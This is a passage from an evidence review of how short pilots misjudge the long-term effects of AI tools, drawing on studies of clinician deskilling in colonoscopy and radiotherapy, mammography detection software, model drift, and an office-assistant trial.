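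Checking less does little harm if people skip the cases where the AI is reliable and keep checking those where it often fails. Anthropic's staff may have learned to do this. Between August and December 2025, their interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In this case, a pilot run in August would have overstated how much supervision the agent needed by December. But the agent was also improving during those months, and a higher success rate does not rule out rare, serious errors that nobody noticed.

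## Do people lose skill through using AI?

Besides checking less carefully, people who work with AI may become worse at the work itself. *Deskilling* is a loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a period of doing it with a machine. Most pilots can't detect it because they measure only how people perform with the tool. If deskilling occurs, their results are too favourable wherever staff will later have to work without the AI or correct its mistakes. If people instead learn from the AI, the results understate its benefits.

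### Why assisted results hide the loss

Suppose a doctor working alone finds 80% of the abnormal growths in patients' bowels, and an AI finds 90%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, and find 98%. If the doctor's own rate later falls to 60%, together they still find 96%. The doctor has become much worse, but the assisted rate has dropped by only two points, too little for a pilot of ordinary size to detect.

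Comparing the same doctor with and without the AI is even more misleading. At first, the AI raises detection from 80% to 98%, a gain of 18 points. After the doctor's skill has declined, it raises detection from 60% to 96%, a gain of 36 points. The AI now seems twice as useful, although patients are slightly worse off than when it was new. Compared with the doctor's original 80%, the gain has shrunk to 16 points.

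People may perform poorly without AI for reasons other than losing a skill. A trainee who has always worked with AI may never have acquired the skill, and an experienced doctor may still have it but search less thoroughly when the AI is off. Testing people before and after they start using AI can detect a loss, but finding out what trainees would have learned without AI requires a comparison group who trained without it. If the problem is effort, performance should recover quickly once people know they have no backup, whereas a lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

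### Two colonoscopy studies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for polyps (growths on the bowel lining). The most important polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

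Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose work Zhou reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. After that, the AI was on for some procedures and off for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

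The detection rate in these unassisted procedures fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Adjusting for differences such as patients' age and sex gave an odds ratio of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a substantial drop.

Nobody had randomly assigned doctors or centres to go without AI altogether, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been more tired or more rushed. The time they spent inspecting the bowel would help to test this, but Zhou notes that the study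 did not report it.

The mix of patients also changed, with women making up 62% of the earlier group and 55% of the later one. This difference can't explain the decline, because doctors found adenomas more often in men, whose share had risen. The unadjusted odds ratio is about 0.73, so the adjustment made the decline look slightly larger. But the groups may have differed in ways nobody recorded, and Zhou found it unclear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random.

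Even if the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with almost three decades of experience could lose it in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less far across the screen when an AI was on, a habit that might carry over to days without it. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the Polish researchers, told Fortune (2025) that over-reliance was probably part of the cause. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the team thinks continuous exposure can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without AI, which describes less effort rather than less ability.

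A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear decline in skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. It measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced doctors, that share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

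The combined rate of the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. Most of the overall increase from the first phase to the final one reflects a change in who did the procedures, not lasting learning. Three doctors with below-average rates did only 56 of the 476 procedures in the final phase. If all seven had kept their original rates, the group's rate would have risen to 35.8%. Pedersen and colleagues' model, which allows for differences between doctors, gives an odds ratio of 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) for the final phase compared with the first.

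| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctor had to find | An adenoma of any size | A polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Later rate without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Later rates the interval allows | About 17% to 26% | About 23% to 31% |
| AI use at the time of the later measurement | About half of all procedures | None |

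The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. The Norwegian interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, and the Polish one from a fall of two points to a fall of 11. A fall of three or four points would fit both. Dividing the Norwegian odds ratio by the Polish one gives 1.35, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.98 to 1.86, so the difference could be due to chance. The Norwegian figure also comes from a model that did not adjust for patients' age, sex or reason for the examination.

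There may also be a real difference between the results, because the studies measured different things. The Norwegian outcome left out polyps under 5 mm, so it would not show a decline limited to those polyps. It also relied on doctors' estimates of size, whereas the Polish outcome counted only adenomas and cancers.

The doctors' exposure to AI differed too. The experienced Norwegians did about 180 procedures each in the AI phase, but their detection rate did not rise. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to the tool, and several found its sound signal disturbing. People who hardly rely on an AI should perform about as well once it is removed.

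The way the AI was removed could matter most. The Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without it, while the Norwegians stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after removal. That would make sense if the Polish decline happened because doctors made less effort, since doctors who know the AI is not coming back have a reason to search properly again. A brief dip would also be hard to see in the Norwegian average. If each experienced doctor's rate had dropped to 22% for the first 20 procedures after removal and then recovered, the average for the whole phase would have fallen by less than one point.

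Neither study had a control group of doctors who never used AI. This matters especially for the less experienced Norwegians, whose final phase came on average 17 months after their first. Ordinary practice could have improved their skills over that time and hidden some deskilling. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found no decline in unassisted detection over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues think the study has the same problem.

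Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting any loss of skill is. For colonoscopy, there is moderate evidence against a large, lasting loss among experienced doctors after a few months of using AI, and weak evidence of a temporary loss while they are still using it.

Even a temporary decline in skill could distort trials of the AI. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the adenoma detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether part of this gap arose because the doctors had become worse at unassisted procedures, as in the invented example where the gain seems to double. Zhou points out that this depends on whether the doctors doing the unassisted procedures in each trial had also been using AI.

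### A year in radiation oncology

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) examines software that drafts radiotherapy plans, which have to deliver enough radiation to destroy a tumour while sparing the organs around it. This software takes over more of the job than a tool that marks spots on a screen. The researchers followed its first 12 months of routine use at a North American hospital group with five sites. The 42 participants were doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, the specialists who work out the details of each plan. The team held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff explained their thinking as they worked.

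Planning became 15% faster and the plans improved slightly, but after a few months one senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." A dosimetrist who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. Around the middle of the year, the complaints became more specific, and by month nine at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. A six-month pilot would have measured the time saved but ended before staff reported most of these problems.

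It is hard to tell how much skill the staff lost. The closest thing to a test was an informal workshop exercise in which a couple of dosimetrists made a plan without AI. They took longer than they used to, but so few people tried it, and only once, that the slowdown could have come from a lack of recent practice that a few more plans would have fixed.

Interviews are a poor substitute for a skill test because people often misjudge how AI affects their work. The developers in METR's first experiment thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Clinicians could likewise fail to notice a real decline in their skills, or mistake worry about their jobs for a decline. Some participants feared becoming "AI babysitters", and one person's doubts can easily spread to others in a workshop.

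During the year, the researchers also responded to the early complaints by adding a display that showed how colleagues had handled the AI's suggestions and why. Participants said this helped them maintain their manual skills, so the original software might have done more harm than the study found. The study is good evidence that experts can feel their skills slipping while every official measure improves, but weak evidence of how much skill they lose.

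### Testing people after the AI is gone

Experiments can measure unaided performance directly by giving some people AI, taking it away and then testing everyone. Most such experiments have studied people still learning the task, so they show whether AI hinders people from acquiring a skill, not whether experts lose one.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, it involved nearly 1,000 students and four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that had safeguards, and the rest with only textbooks and notes. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Bastani and colleagues think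 these students had used the chatbot as a "crutch" during practice. The safeguards largely prevented this harm, so a tool's design can matter as much as the decision to use it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect in adults. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a software library new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz on the library without AI, and the group that had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower. The paper calls this a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The assistant did not significantly change how long the tasks took.

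The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them more. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. The four who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the difference may reflect how keen they were to learn.

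Earlier versions of this experiment show how hard it is to measure what people can do without AI. In one, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings. A company that tests its staff without supervision could easily miss a decline in their unaided skills.

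AI may also make people quicker to give up. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total, each lasting about 15 minutes or less. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of them had help from an AI that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

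Much of that gap may come from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. After all exclusions, the AI group had lost six of 191 people and the control group 43 of 163, so the control group probably kept fewer people who were bad at fractions.

The second experiment avoided this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to six points (71% solved compared with 77%), and the difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76% of the questions and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

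Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so they could skip questions without losing money. The experiments therefore don't separate the effects of missed practice from those of lower effort, and a professional whose mistakes have consequences might not give up as easily. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

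Not every experiment has found harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

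There is fairly strong evidence that people learn less when AI does the task for them, but AI does not always reduce learning. Most of the experiments on this measured effects over minutes to weeks, no longer than a typical pilot. The closest evidence on long-run effects comes from older software. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and others of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This shows that people can lose working skills over years of automation, but not how quickly they would lose them with AI.

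### Do people need to keep the skill?

People have given up many skills without much regret. Few drivers who use satellite navigation mind being worse at finding their own way. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted by Lenharo, hopes people will think about which skills they want to keep and which they are willing to hand over. Losing a skill is a drawback to weigh against the tool's benefits, and sometimes a minor one.

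How small depends partly on how often people have to work without the tool. Let g be the gain in cases with AI and ℓ the loss in cases without it, both compared with performance before the AI arrived. If a share q of cases go without AI, the average change is

(1 − q)·g − q·ℓ

If we take the two colonoscopy figures at face value, AI raises detection by eight points, and unaided detection falls by six. Detection then rises by an average of 7.9 points if AI is unavailable for 1% of procedures, but by only 1.4 points if it is unavailable for 47%, as in the later Polish period. The loss outweighs the gain once more than 57% of procedures go without AI. Deskilling alone is therefore little reason for a hospital to reject AI if it uses it nearly all the time, but it is a much greater concern if the hospital uses AI only on alternate days.

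The average is less reassuring when the AI fails everywhere at once. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist also quoted by the Science Media Centre, gives the example of a cyberattack. A clinic could postpone most routine colonoscopies for a week, but patients midway through radiotherapy can't wait as easily. One of the dosimetrists in Ehsan and colleagues' study said she would struggle to keep up with her caseload without the software.

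A skill is also worth keeping if people need it to check the AI. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because programmers can easily fix mistakes in syntax, the grammar of a programming language, with a web search or an AI query. Programmers can probably forget some syntax without much harm, but those responsible for catching the AI's errors still need to be able to find them.

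Some skills matter because others depend on them. Liu and colleagues accept that a calculator can do fractions, but argue that children who never master them will struggle with algebra. This is a good reason to limit AI in schools. It applies less to an accountant who learned fractions decades ago and now lets software do them.

At work, the greater risk may be to people who have not been hired yet. Staff in today's pilots mostly learned their jobs without AI, and even the less experienced Norwegian endoscopists had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. If 5% of a hospital's doctors leave each year and are replaced by new doctors who trained with AI, those new doctors will hold about 40% of the posts after ten years. A pilot with today's staff can't show how well they will cope when the AI is wrong.

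## What did long follow-up show for clinical decision support?

Modern AI has not been in hospitals long enough to show how it performs after 10 or 20 years, but simpler diagnostic software has. The best record is for *computer-aided detection*, which marks suspicious areas on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). US hospitals began using it in the late 1990s, and researchers have since checked hundreds of thousands of readings made with it against cancer registries. Early studies made the software look considerably better than it later proved to be.

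### Early promise in mammography

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the software in 1998. Radiologists were supposed to read each mammogram on their own first, then look at the software's marks and decide whether any needed follow-up. The review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes two encouraging early studies. In one, from 2000, radiologists had missed 21% of cancers, and the software could have cut those misses by 77%, raising the share of cancers found from 79% to about 95%. In the other, by Freer and Ulissey, the number of cancers found rose by 19.5% when the software was introduced. The *recall rate*, the share of women called back for more tests, also rose, from 6.5% to 7.7%.

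The 95% figure assumes that radiologists act on every correct mark. In Freer and Ulissey's study, the radiologists rejected 97.4% of all marks, so they could easily have dismissed a correct one.

Some clinical studies used a design that could hardly show harm. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes this design, called *sequential reading*, in which a radiologist records an opinion without the software and then immediately looks again with it. The second look can add cancers to the total, but radiologists were not supposed to drop a finding because the software had missed it. If a radiologist searches less carefully the first time because she expects the software's help, the study also credits the software with cancers she would otherwise have found herself.

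The software spread quickly once Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, raised its payment in 2002. Radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001, but for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008. *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) quotes the statistician Donald Berry, who gave further reasons for its popularity: manufacturers built it into digital mammography machines, the marks comforted radiologists, and relying on them might help in a malpractice suit.

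The strongest favourable evidence came from a British trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), which included 31,057 women at three English centres. It tested whether one radiologist with computer-aided detection software could match two radiologists without it. For about 28 in every 30 women, the centres used both methods on the same mammograms. Two radiologists found 199 of 227 cancers, and one radiologist with the software found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% with two radiologists and 3.9% with one radiologist and the software, a difference of about five women per 1,000.

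This is good evidence that the software could replace a second reader under trial conditions. Two readers find more small cancers than one, so the trial also suggested that the software would help a radiologist working alone. Most American practices used it with a single radiologist.

### Results from routine use

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led the first large study of routine use in the United States, published in 2007. It covered 43 facilities, seven of which adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. Imaging Technology News (2007) reported that *specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist correctly clears, fell from 90.2% to 87.2% at those seven. False alarms therefore rose from 98 to 128 per 1,000 women without cancer. The biopsy rate rose by 19.7%. *Sensitivity*, the share of cancers found, rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but chance could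 explain the increase because only 156 of the women screened with the software had cancer.

Fenton's second study (2011) covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 facilities, 25 of which had used the software for an average of 27.5 months. According to NEJM Clinician, specificity at those 25 facilities fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, or five more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. The software still didn't help radiologists find more cancers. The detection rate fell from 3.6 to 3.2 per 1,000 mammograms, but MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) reports that the difference disappeared after adjustment for patients' characteristics and the year of the mammogram.

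The loss of specificity in the second study was a sixth of that in the first, possibly because radiologists adapted. Fenton told Yee that the first study covered the initial period of adoption, and Lehman and colleagues make a similar point about radiologists' learning curves. If radiologists gradually learn which marks to ignore, false alarms should become less common the longer they use the system.

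Adaptation is unlikely to explain most of the difference, however. The facilities in the first study had used the software for 18 months on average. Suppose every facility in the second study also lost three points of specificity for its first 18 months. For the average loss over 27.5 months to be only half a point, specificity in the remaining 9.5 months would have to be about 4.2 points higher than before the software arrived:

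(27.5 × 0.5 − 18 × 3)/9.5 ≈ −4.2

This calculation is rough, because some facilities had used the software for much longer than others. But direct checks don't support adaptation either. In the first study, leaving out each facility's first three months with the software did not reduce the loss.

The small sample is a more likely explanation, since one or two unusual facilities out of seven can shift the average a long way. Newer versions of the software may also have produced fewer false marks. The first study probably overestimated the problem of false alarms, while the earlier clinical studies had overestimated how much the software helped find cancer.

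Lehman and colleagues had much more data on digital mammograms. They compared 495,818 that radiologists read with the software between 2003 and 2009 to 129,807 read without it.

| Measure | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Chance could explain all of these differences. The results didn't change when the team excluded each radiologist's first year of using the software, so a longer pilot probably wouldn't have revealed a benefit that shorter ones missed.

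The most worrying result came from the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and others without it. They found 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Deskilling can't explain this difference, because the same radiologists did better unaided. They may have relied too much on the software's marks. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to report a visible abnormality if the software had not marked it. But the facilities with and without the software may have differed in other ways, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup.

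### Why the early benefit disappeared

At best, the software would help a radiologist find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, according to Lehman and colleagues. She would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. A radiologist in a study might examine each mark carefully, but few could do so for years with a full list of patients every day.

Fenton told Yee that doctors in ordinary practice may not follow the instructions as strictly as those in a study. In Yee's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, the breast imaging consultant Bonnie Rush said some radiologists looked at the marks before the image, which can lead to unnecessary biopsies. In the same article, the radiologist Wendie Berg wondered whether her colleagues were becoming complacent about the kinds of abnormality that the software often missed. None of the studies can separate the effects of observation,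 selection and declining vigilance.

Some specialists rejected the findings. Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico, objected that Fenton's second study used data from 1998 to 2006 and that the software had since improved greatly. Matthew Gromet's study of 231,221 mammograms had also found that the software raised sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. Lehman and colleagues' later data, from digital mammography, weaken Linver's objection but don't remove it, because suppliers could release a better version after any study ended. By 2015, Fenton was arguing in an editorial, covered by Imaging Technology News (2015), that Medicare should stop paying for the software.

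Nobody randomly assigned American facilities to use it, so the studies of routine use can't rule out a small benefit. They are still strong evidence that the gain of about 20% in the early studies did not carry over to ordinary practice.

### Does modern AI do better?

The largest trial of modern AI for mammograms is MASAI, in Sweden. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two screening methods between April 2021 and December 2022 (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI scored each mammogram's risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas.

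Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that, in the first results, radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. These tend to be more aggressive, and some are ones that the radiologists missed. Counting them required following each woman for two years after her screening.

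| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (calculated) | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial had a *non-inferiority* design, which tests whether a new method is at most a set margin worse than the old one, in this case 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% above the control group's rate, so the AI group's result narrowly met the non-inferiority criterion.

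The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, a difference of only 11 cases. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. The result is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Many reports nevertheless described the result as a 12% reduction. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) said AI had "achieved" one, and the software's maker put it in a headline (ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026)).

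The measured improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It would have risen from 73.8% to 78.4% (338/431) even if AI had found its 76 extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers.

If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. It had 11 fewer, and even the most favourable end of the confidence interval is only about 33 fewer. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have gone undiagnosed for more than two years. Two years of follow-up can't show whether finding them early saves lives or leads to treatment that some women never needed.

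MASAI followed the women for years, but it did not measure how long-term use affects the radiologists. All the screening took place within 20 months, and the main results combine early and late readings. If radiologists had started to check less carefully after a year, the average would have hidden much of the change. Radiologists who read 44% less also get less practice, which could matter when the AI fails.

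The trial is strong evidence that this method was safe enough over two years in the Swedish screening programme, but weaker evidence about other places. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that the trial tested one AI system on one type of machine, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

Results vary between programmes. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found that recall rates with AI were 20% lower in a Danish programme, 13% higher in a Spanish one and about the same in MASAI. It attributes such differences to where each programme sets the AI's threshold and how it resolves disagreements. The saving in workload also depends on the threshold, so a hospital that uses the same software with different settings may get a very different result.

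### How many other systems have researchers followed for years?

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, reviewed 67 papers on decision support in hospitals. They sorted the results by how long each system had been in place, which gave 70 study time-points. Thirty-three of these (47%) fell within the first six months, but the latest was 18 years after the system was introduced.

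Studies from the first year of use more often reported what clinicians thought the system had achieved, such as better care or saved time. After a year, studies more often mentioned workload and how the system fitted into existing routines, among other workplace issues. After five years, some studies reported clinicians working around the system's limitations. A pilot could miss these workarounds because people need time to find out what the system can't do and invent an alternative.

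These differences may not show how any one system changed, because only five of the 67 papers covered more than one period. The review mostly compares new systems in some hospitals with old systems in others. Hospitals also tend to abandon systems that work badly, so those still running after five years are likely to be better than average. The long-term results therefore probably overstate how well a newly bought system would perform.

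There is even less evidence on AI. Most of the papers were about systems that follow fixed rules. Of the systems that the review classes as AI, only a tool for blood transfusions had been in place for more than two years when researchers studied it.

Primary care has the same gap. Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, found 11 studies lasting about one to 12 months. Only two had safety outcomes chosen in advance, and none reported how often clinicians followed or overrode the AI. Without that information, the studies could not have shown a decline in clinicians' vigilance even if they had run for ten years.

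### A bed alarm that staff liked less after the first year

A hospital in Basel, Switzerland, used an AI system on a ward for older people with delirium, who are at high risk of falling. The system uses radar to warn nurses when a patient is leaving bed. In a 2021 survey, staff who had tried it alongside a camera-based rival strongly preferred the radar. *Long-Term Staff Acceptance of an AI-Supported Radar-Based Bed-Exit Surveillance System* (Götz, Eichenbrenner and colleagues, 2026) reports repeat surveys from 2022 and 2024.

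| Year | Estimated share of positive answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 95.4% | 88.0% to 98.3% |
| 2022 | 73.6% | 50.8% to 88.2% |
| 2024 | 86.4% | 72.6% to 93.8% |

The first survey would have led decision-makers to overestimate how much staff would like the system later, and the second would probably have led them to underestimate it. Fading novelty may explain part of the initial drop. The radar may also have looked especially good in 2021 because its rival could not reliably detect patients leaving a bed in its lowest position. Götz and colleagues suggest that the pandemic made 2022 unusually bad, because nurses had to put on protective equipment before responding to an alarm in an isolation room.

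Staff became more positive about mobile alerts and ease of use, but favourable answers about false alarms fell by 42 percentage points between 2021 and 2024. The manufacturer had been improving the system's accuracy throughout, so nurses may have become less tolerant of false alarms, rather than the alarms getting worse.

The survey is weak evidence for any of these explanations. It collected only 52 questionnaires over the three years, and changes on individual questions were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody can tell whether individual nurses changed their minds or different nurses replied.

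### Prompts that kept working

Some benefits last longer than a typical pilot. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied an algorithm that predicts which cancer patients are at high risk of dying within six months. The aim was to get doctors to talk with these patients about their illness and what mattered most to them. Each week, doctors received a list of the high-risk patients they were about to see and a comparison of their record on these conversations with their colleagues'. They also got a text message on the morning of each appointment, unless they opted out.

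The trial included 20,506 patients at nine clinics. All the clinics began without the prompts, then groups of them started using the system in random order at four-week intervals until every clinic had it in week 17. Follow-up continued to week 40, so each clinic used the system for 24 to 36 weeks.

Doctors recorded a conversation in 3.4% of appointments with high-risk patients before the prompts and 13.5% afterwards. The rate rose during the rollout and then levelled off. Fewer patients received chemotherapy or similar treatment in their last two weeks of life (7.5% compared with 10.4%), but intensive care, hospice use and deaths in hospital showed no clear change.

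The fourfold increase probably overstates the effect of the prompts. Adjusted for differences between clinics and changes over time, the odds ratio was 2.62, which would mean a rise from 3.4% to about 8.4%. The evidence that the effect lasted is also weaker than the evidence that it occurred, because every clinic had the prompts after week 16. Something else could have encouraged these conversations in the last few months and hidden a decline in the prompts' effect.

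Even so, the result differs from that of the clinical trial alerts described earlier, which doctors answered less and less often over a similar period. The weekly comparisons with colleagues may have helped keep doctors' attention. The trial is moderate evidence that a benefit can persist for six to eight months while the prompts continue, but it didn't test whether doctors would keep having these conversations without the prompts.

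### When the tool becomes less accurate

A tool's results can change even if its users behave exactly as they did in the pilot. *Drift*, a change in a model's performance over time, can occur when patients change, for example when a new disease arrives. It can also occur when records change. If telephone appointments replace visits, fewer patients have a recent blood pressure reading for the model to use. The supplier may also release a new version that gives different scores to the same patients.

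If errors become more common among new and experienced users at the same time, drift is a more likely cause than declining vigilance, because drift depends on the calendar date rather than on how long someone has used the system.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) measured drift in a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses for more than five million patients. The model estimates each patient's risk of dying or going into hospital within 90 days. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, 18.3% died or went into hospital within that time in 2016, compared with 14.3% in 2020. The model wrongly flagged about 18,300 more people in 2020 than in 2016.

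No significant drift appeared between 2016 and 2018, so a two-year pilot over that period would have suggested that the model was stable. But the pandemic later changed how patients used health care.

The model didn't become much worse at picking out high-risk patients. It flagged 48.4% of those who later died or went into hospital in 2016 and 47.8% in 2020. The main change was that these outcomes became rarer, falling from 3.76% of patients to 2.97%. If the model had kept finding exactly 48.4% of them and still flagged 9.99% of patients, the share of correct flags would have been

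48.4% × 2.97/9.99 = 14.4%

About 3.9 of the four percentage points the model lost came from the outcomes becoming rarer. This may be why removing the variables that had changed most did not reduce the drift. Retraining would do little to recover those 3.9 points as long as the model still had to flag a tenth of patients.

In other cases, the remedy is to recalibrate the model by adjusting how its scores lead to decisions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites, where the images differed enough from earlier ones that the team had to reset the threshold. Differences between machines can cause this problem, and *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* warns that unrepresentative training images can reduce accuracy. A hospital that replaces its scanner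 after a pilot may therefore need to test the AI again, even if the software is the same.

A model's accuracy doesn't always drift. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* tracked a model that predicts the results of blood cultures, which are tests for bacteria in the blood. Its accuracy remained stable from October 2021 to September 2022, even though the hospital was treating COVID-19 patients and the model's training data had included none. Good evidence shows that drift can make a pilot's results too favourable, but these cases differ too much to give a typical yearly rate of drift. An update can also make a tool more accurate than it was in the pilot, so the pilot would understate its later benefit.

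## What did longer follow-up show for AI at work?

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so research on generative AI at work covers far less time than the decades of records on mammography software. Some studies have followed AI assistants for several months, long enough to see whether the first weeks were typical. Factory surveys and national employment records cover longer periods but contain little about how individual people do their jobs.

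### Six months with an office assistant

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, report a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers, and half of them, chosen at random, got access for six months. Microsoft's software logged how long people spent on each activity, but not what they wrote. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

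The share of workers with access who used Copilot in a given week fell from 55% at the start to about 37% in the last two months. A pilot that measured use in the first week would have overstated the later level by about half. Novelty probably explains part of the decline, although some firms also held training sessions at the start.

The time people spent on email followed a different path. It dropped in the first month and stayed lower throughout the study.

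| Hours per week | Before the trial | Change due to access | Estimated change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| "Concentration time" | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Video meetings | 5.2 | No clear change | No clear change |
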